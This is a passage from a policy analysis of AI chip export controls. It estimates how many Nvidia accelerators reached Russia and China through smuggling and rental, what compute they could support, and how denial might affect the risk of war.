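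War also offered Japan a way to get the oil it lacked, and in early 1942 it captured the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. Russia could not solve its chip problem by invading Estonia or Poland. Even if it seized a modern chip factory, the factory would soon stop without foreign engineers, spare parts and chemicals. This would be just as true under a tight embargo, so it is a better reason to expect restraint than Russia's record of not attacking NATO since 2022. The reason is weaker if a government wants revenge on its former suppliers or hopes to frighten them into selling again.

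## AI chips in Russia and how far the case applies to other rivals

Ordinary chips make up nearly all the electronics in Russia's weapons, so the trade in them is only indirect evidence about controls on AI accelerators. But Russia has also bought AI hardware from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's accelerators. This much smaller trade is the closest the Russian case comes to a direct test of denying AI chips.

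### Nvidia products in the customs records

On 5 December 2026 the Finnish public broadcaster Yle published an analysis of customs records since the invasion. More than 300 companies had sold Russian buyers Nvidia products worth over €100 million, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*. TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026) adds that some of the buyers supply the arms industry directly. Most of the goods were already under American or European sanctions when they shipped.

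The 300 sellers averaged about $360,000 in sales, for a total of about $110 million. Russia spent about that much on semiconductors every 16 days in 2023. Most of the sellers made only one sale. Nearly 80 have appeared on American or European sanctions lists, but a listing has little effect on a company that has already made its only sale.

The sellers were in China, the UAE, Thailand, Serbia and Finland. One Finnish company, Luminor, supplied Nvidia chips at least once to Mayak, a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions, and Luminor's chief executive faces charges of violating sanctions. A second Finnish company appears in the paperwork for a shipment of Nvidia equipment from Turkey to Mayak. The second company's owner denies breaking sanctions, RBC-Ukraine reports.

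Some traders advertise openly. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, published in November 2026, describes Runli Tech, a company in the southern Chinese city of Foshan that offers restricted Nvidia products on a Russian-language Telegram channel. On 12 October Runli advertised 80 servers with Nvidia's B300 accelerators, or 640 accelerators at eight per server. It said the servers were in Malaysia and would go to Russia through Hong Kong. Even at the price of the older H100, the accelerators would be worth about $19 million, more than a sixth of the value of everything Yle found.

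WireScreen also found trade records of Runli Tech shipping semiconductors and servers to Russian companies within the past three years, so it is at least a real supplier. But its advertisement does not prove that it had the servers it offered.

On 16 November the United States introduced licence requirements for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Three days later Runli Tech warned customers that stock in Malaysia or Hong Kong "no longer guarantees the possibility of legal re-export". American law already forbade sending such chips to Russia, so the warning may have been partly meant to hurry buyers, but it also suggests that the company expected trouble getting more chips out of Malaysia.

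### Nvidia modules in drones and missiles

The Nvidia parts in Russian weapons are small computer modules that run AI models on robots and drones, not data-centre chips. Investigators have found the Jetson Orin, which fits in one hand. It can recognise a target in a camera image, but nobody would use it to train a large model.

TechSpot lists three weapons that contained an Nvidia module: the S-71M Monochrome cruise missile, the V2U drone and the MS001, a variant of the Shahed. Investigators dated the module in the missile to March 2025, so Russia got it three years into the controls. Nvidia said it sold these modules to students, developers and start-ups, and that it would cut off any distributor that broke the export rules. A distributor can easily mistake a Russian agent for one of these customers.

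Nvidia parts are still rare in the wreckage of Russian weapons. Ukraine's military intelligence has identified nine, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Yle probe finds 300+ firms shipped $108 million of Nvidia chips* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *Over $108 Million in Nvidia Chips Reached Russia Despite Sanctions* that the agency's database now lists 6,284 foreign components from 213 weapon systems. These counts do not show how many drones carry an Nvidia module, but they are consistent with the Ukrainian view that machine vision is not yet widespread on Russian drones.

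### Why $108 million is not the whole trade

An H100 costs roughly $30,000. If Russian buyers had spent the whole $108 million on accelerators at that price, they would have got:

$108,000,000 ÷ $30,000 = 3,600 accelerators

The assumed price is realistic. The Singaporean company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 each, according to Grunewald (2026), *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* Yle's total must represent fewer than 3,600 accelerators, because it includes other Nvidia products and Russian buyers usually pay extra.

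A report from 2024 points to a much larger trade. Bloomberg found that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia in five months. According to TechSpot, records identified H100s in 998 of them, the whole batch was worth around $300 million, and the exports were legal under Indian trade rules. The average price of $270,000 is about right for a server with eight accelerators:

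998 × 8 = 7,984 accelerators

One Indian company therefore seems to have sent Russia nearly three times as much AI hardware, by value, as Yle found for the whole war. At least one of these totals must be incomplete, and it is more likely to be Yle's. A customs form may describe such a machine as a Dell server without mentioning Nvidia, so a search for Nvidia products would miss it. The customs data available to foreign researchers are also less complete after 2023.

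Some imports of Intel processors also seem to be missing from Russian customs records. TechSpot reports that customs figures showed Russia's Intel processor imports falling by 95% in 2024. Yet the Russian computer maker Rikor said it had bought more than 120,000 processors that year, about 30% more than in 2023. An industry executive suggested that the word "processor" was often left out of the records.

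The Indian servers and the products Yle reported amount to at most about 11,600 accelerators in total, if the two do not overlap. Russia may have more. According to RBC-Ukraine, the technology channel Gamers Nexus reported that H100s and the newer H200s had reached Russia through Chinese shell companies, but nobody has published a count.

### What 8,000 accelerators could train

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job uses perhaps 40% of that. Suppose someone put all the H100s from India in one data centre, with fast connections between them, and ran them for 90 days (7.8 million seconds):

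8,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations

Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to outside estimates. One lot of smuggled servers could therefore have been enough to train a model on that scale, if the buyer also had the data and engineers. There is no sign that anyone in Russia did this, and the servers may have gone to many different customers.

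The leading American companies work on a much larger scale. Elon Musk's xAI opened its Colossus data centre in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s, which could do the same calculation in about a week. Even Megaspeed, which rents computing power to Chinese companies and is not a leading AI developer, bought about 17 times as many Nvidia chips as the Indian company sent to Russia. Russia's known supply could support a serious national AI programme, but not one at the frontier.

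### How much of Russia's lag the controls explain

Russia is not developing frontier AI models and uses advanced chips mainly to support its defence industry, according to WireScreen. Its main AI developers are Sberbank, which makes the GigaChat models, and the internet company Yandex. Russian firms also build on models that Chinese companies publish for free, and so benefit from accelerators they did not have to import. Yandex said in 2025 that it had used Alibaba's Qwen as the starting point for training one of its models, and T-Bank has also adapted Qwen.

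Russia was already behind in supercomputing before the war. In November 2021 it had seven of the world's 500 fastest listed supercomputers, while the United States had 149. The fastest Russian one, Yandex's Chervonenkis, had 1,592 Nvidia accelerators, a fifth of the number that later arrived from India.

The war then drove away engineers and foreign investors. The breakup of Yandex gives some idea of the loss. In 2024 its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business and kept a group of engineers and data centres abroad under the name Nebius. Nvidia invested in Nebius that December, and in September 2025 Microsoft agreed to buy at least $17.4 billion of computing power from it. Engineers from the same company did far better outside Russia, but they gained Western capital and customers as well as legal access to chips, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the controls.

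A lack of money alone does not explain the lag. At $30,000 each, 100,000 accelerators would cost about $3 billion, excluding the building and power supply. Sberbank earned more than five times that in 2024 and could have afforded a very large cluster, but it would have had trouble buying the chips openly, running them without Nvidia's support and hiding them from American investigators. Russian data centres were also short of memory and storage in October 2026.

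Grunewald relays an allegation that one broker helped move about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. If traders could get that many into China, they could probably have brought more than a few thousand to Russia for a buyer willing to pay. The comparison is not conclusive, because failed orders leave no customs records. But the small Russian total probably reflects weak demand as much as strict controls, and the controls probably explain less than half of Russia's lag.

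### Chips that guide a drone and chips that train a model

| | Transistor in a Geran drone | Jetson module | Data-centre accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number needed | 8–12 German ones per drone, under 500,000 a year | One per weapon | Tens of thousands or more in one cluster |
| Price | About $6 or less | Hundreds of dollars to about $2,000 | About $30,000 |
| Makers | Many | Nvidia, with some competitors | A few designers, most of them using TSMC |
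| Tracing | Usually no serial number | Serial number, but sold to the public | Serial number, few large buyers, visible power use |
| Service | None | Software | Software, repairs, cooling and fast networking |

The table leaves out what may be the most important difference. A drone needs a fixed number of parts, so a factory that has enough transistors gains nothing from getting more. An AI developer can almost always use more accelerators, either to train a larger model or to serve more users. Each accelerator the controls block therefore reduces what the developer can do, and controls that stop only some shipments can still be useful.

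The loss is smaller than the number of missing chips suggests, because a developer with less computing power can often reach the same result later. Suppose that the computing power behind the leading models grows fourfold each year, and that rivals differ in nothing else. The delay in years is then:

log(how many times less computing power) ÷ log 4

A developer with half as much computing power falls six months behind, and one with a tenth as much falls about 20 months behind. Controls on AI chips are therefore better suited to delaying a rival than to stopping it.

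Jetson modules are probably harder to deny than accelerators and easier to deny than transistors. If Russia put one $500 module in each of the 40,000 Geran-2s it hoped to make in a year, it would need $20 million worth. That many would fit on a few shipping pallets, but not in a few suitcases. A drone maker could also use a competitor's module instead.

### The argument that AI chips are easier to deny

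Very few factories can make accelerators, which is why Fedasiuk and Torres want tighter limits on lithography machines. The Russian evidence partly supports them, since the controls on chipmaking equipment probably held better than those on chips.

Accelerators are also hard to hide in large numbers because they are heavy and use a lot of electricity. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 100,000 accelerators would weigh about 1,600 tonnes with their servers. Grunewald describes a Bangkok firm, OBON, that reportedly received at least $2.5 billion of servers. Those would need over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in a country with only a few hundred megawatts in total, so a supplier could have asked where OBON planned to run them.

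Nvidia can also count its products after the sale, which Texas Instruments could hardly do with microcontrollers. At the US government's request, Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of its 136,000 chips. It later said it had located "substantially" all the rest. Megaspeed denies smuggling. This evidence does not establish where every chip was, but Nvidia could compare its count with a known total.

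Future chips might report their own location. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) points out that export controls govern sales but do not verify where a chip ends up, and proposes building a small 5G radio into the accelerator's package. An inspector's computer sends the chip a random number through a nearby base station, and the chip returns a coded reply that no other device can produce. If the reply arrives quickly enough, the chip must be near the base station, and it receives permission to keep working for a short time. The chip stops working if that permission is not renewed.

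A smuggler could try to relay the signal through optical fibre from a forbidden country. Light in fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so the longest relay that could go unnoticed is roughly:

200 km × variation in honest reply times (in milliseconds) ÷ 2

In the researchers' simulation, honest replies varied by 2.6 milliseconds, which could hide a relay of 260 kilometres. Replies over ordinary 5G varied by about 39 milliseconds, which could hide a relay of nearly 4,000 kilometres. The system rejected every reply relayed over 300 kilometres. However, it is still only a simulation, and it would do nothing about the accelerators companies have already sold.

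### The argument that the leaks would recur

The United States has restricted AI chips to China since October 2022. According to Brookings, the first rules covered the chips, the machines to make them and the parts for those machines, and Washington closed gaps in the rules in 2023. The smuggling that followed looks similar to the smuggling into Russia, but it is much larger.

CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They would have provided between 1 and 40% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a median of 10%. Epoch AI, a research group, added up specific allegations and found that chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s had reportedly been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025, equal to a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself.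 According to SoftwareSeni, a software company's blog, Epoch AI's median estimate of the actual total was about 660,000, within a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* go as high as 1.5 million.

These figures conflict less than they seem to. If China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal and domestic sources, the alleged 300,000 would be 20% of its total stock and 660,000 would be about 35%. Grunewald, who also worked on the CNAS estimate, thinks smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together make up almost half. All of these figures are estimates, because smugglers hide their trade, and courts have tested few of the allegations.

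A Chinese company can rent accelerators in Malaysia and train a model on them without any chip crossing the Chinese border. This is generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company has its headquarters in China. Weapons chips can't be rented this way, because a missile has to carry its microcontroller. For AI chips, even perfect customs checks would therefore leave a large gap, which only a rule about who may use the chips could close.

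China's middlemen also resemble Russia's. Chinese financing filings suggest that the AI developer Moonshot rents banned servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. Grunewald notes that in most of these cases a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had a clear use for. The Indian pharmaceutical company fits that description. Some buyers do not hide their purchases. C4ADS (2026) lists direct purchases by universities and research institutes as one of three ways restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users.

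Refusing to service equipment has been a weaker barrier for accelerators than for lithography machines. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent repair shops in China that salvage parts from dead boards from banned Nvidia products and modify other boards by hand. A data centre can also keep running after losing one accelerator in a hundred, while a fault in a single lithography machine can stop a production line.

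Stronger enforcement has not stopped chip technology from reaching China either, according to Fortune (2026). It counted nearly $420 million in American penalties and forfeitures over such technology in the 12 months to May 2026, far more than the fines over Russia. More than half came from the penalty against Applied Materials, which had illegally shipped China $126 million of its own chipmaking equipment.

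AI chips have also leaked past export controls, but the leaks have weakened the controls less than they did in Russia's case. Russia probably got as many chips in 2023 as before the war. Chinese developers, by contrast, have spent billions of dollars on smuggled and rented accelerators, which suggests that legal and domestic supplies fall well short of what they want.

### Russia and China as targets

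| | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of integrated circuits in 2020 | About $1.25 billion | About $350 billion |
| Domestic chipmaking | 90 nanometres in volume, no accelerators | 7-nanometre class, including Huawei's accelerators |
| Friendly supplier next door | China | None that makes comparable accelerators |
| Power to retaliate | Natural gas, little over chipmaking | Rare earths and much of world manufacturing |
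| American policy on AI chips | Refusal | Conditional sales of some models |
| War when the broad controls began | Yes | No |

The size of China's market makes its demand for AI chips hard to meet through smuggling. Smugglers can supply a Russian drone factory from one room in Hong Kong, but they would have to bring in hundreds of thousands of accelerators every year to satisfy China's AI companies. But a larger market also pays for more elaborate smuggling and gives sellers more reason to resist the controls. Chipmakers had little to gain from lobbying for sales to Russia, whereas Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied to sell more AI chips to China, as Grunewald recalls.

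Russia differs most clearly from China in domestic production. Russia cannot make an accelerator of any quality, so the coalition could deny it AI chips for many years by stopping the smuggling. The Chinese foundry SMIC already makes accelerators for Huawei, though fewer and less capable ones than TSMC makes for Nvidia. Controls on chips also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, and those sales help pay for better designs. Whether denial slows China in the long run therefore depends heavily on the controls on chipmaking equipment.

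Russia's most important advantage is China, which ships most of the restricted goods Russia gets and has no matching ban. China has no neighbour that could play the same role, since Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore can pass on Nvidia's chips or rent them out but do not make a substitute. All three also have reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. The United States could probably close these routes more easily than it could close Hong Kong to Russian buyers, though doing so would burden a lot of legitimate trade.

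China is much better able than Russia to retaliate. Russia's limits on neon exports had little effect, but China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in electric motors, weapons and chipmaking tools. In October 2025 it announced sweeping new licence rules for them. Within weeks Beijing had suspended those rules and Washington had suspended the Affiliates Rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms, a kind of concession Russia never won.

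The United States also no longer refuses all sales of advanced AI chips to China. Since December 2025 it has allowed sales of the H200 on conditions, one of which is that the chips pass through an American testing laboratory, where the government collects a 25% tariff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites some researchers' estimate that Chinese buyers could get just under a million H200s this way. It adds that enforcement will be hard once the chips are in China, where the United States has little leverage. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had arrived by November 2026. Chinese officials have pressed companies to buy domestic chips, which may explain part of the gap. Because the United States sells some chips to China openly, it cannot learn from the Russian case how a full embargo on China would work.

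### Denying chips before a war

Russia was already at war when the broad controls began, and it showed little sign of escalating because of them. China is not at war, and cutting off its chips could affect whether it decides to start one.

The obvious danger in denying chips to China is a war over Taiwan, which Beijing claims and where TSMC makes most of the world's AI accelerators. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that cutting China off from TSMC's chips gives Beijing less to lose from such a war. If fighting destroyed TSMC's factories, China would suffer less than if it still relied on them, while its rivals would lose a great deal. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because an invasion would still risk a war with the United States and the loss of most of China's foreign trade. China's claim to the island is also much older than AI.

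China could not solve its chip shortage by capturing Taiwan's factories because it could not run them, just as Russia could not have run a factory it seized in Europe. But China could still benefit if other countries lost access to the chips those factories make, whereas Russia had no comparable way to gain.

A state denied AI chips could also respond by sabotaging its rivals' AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state will try to disable a rival's AI project if it fears the project could bring a decisive military advantage. They expect spying and cyberattacks first, and perhaps attacks on data centres later. Russian sabotage in Europe mostly targeted support for Ukraine, and no chipmaker had anything that Moscow feared in this way. A state cut off from AI chips would have a more specific target and a stronger motive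 than Russia had.

An AI chip cut-off takes effect slowly, which should make a sudden war less likely. Data centres keep running after sales stop, so the target's existing AI systems do not fail as a navy does without oil. The country falls behind over months and years, during which it can smuggle chips, rent them, build its own or negotiate. Its leaders can wait if they see AI as one industry among many, but if they believe that whoever leads in AI will soon dominate everyone else, each month of delay gives them another reason to act early.
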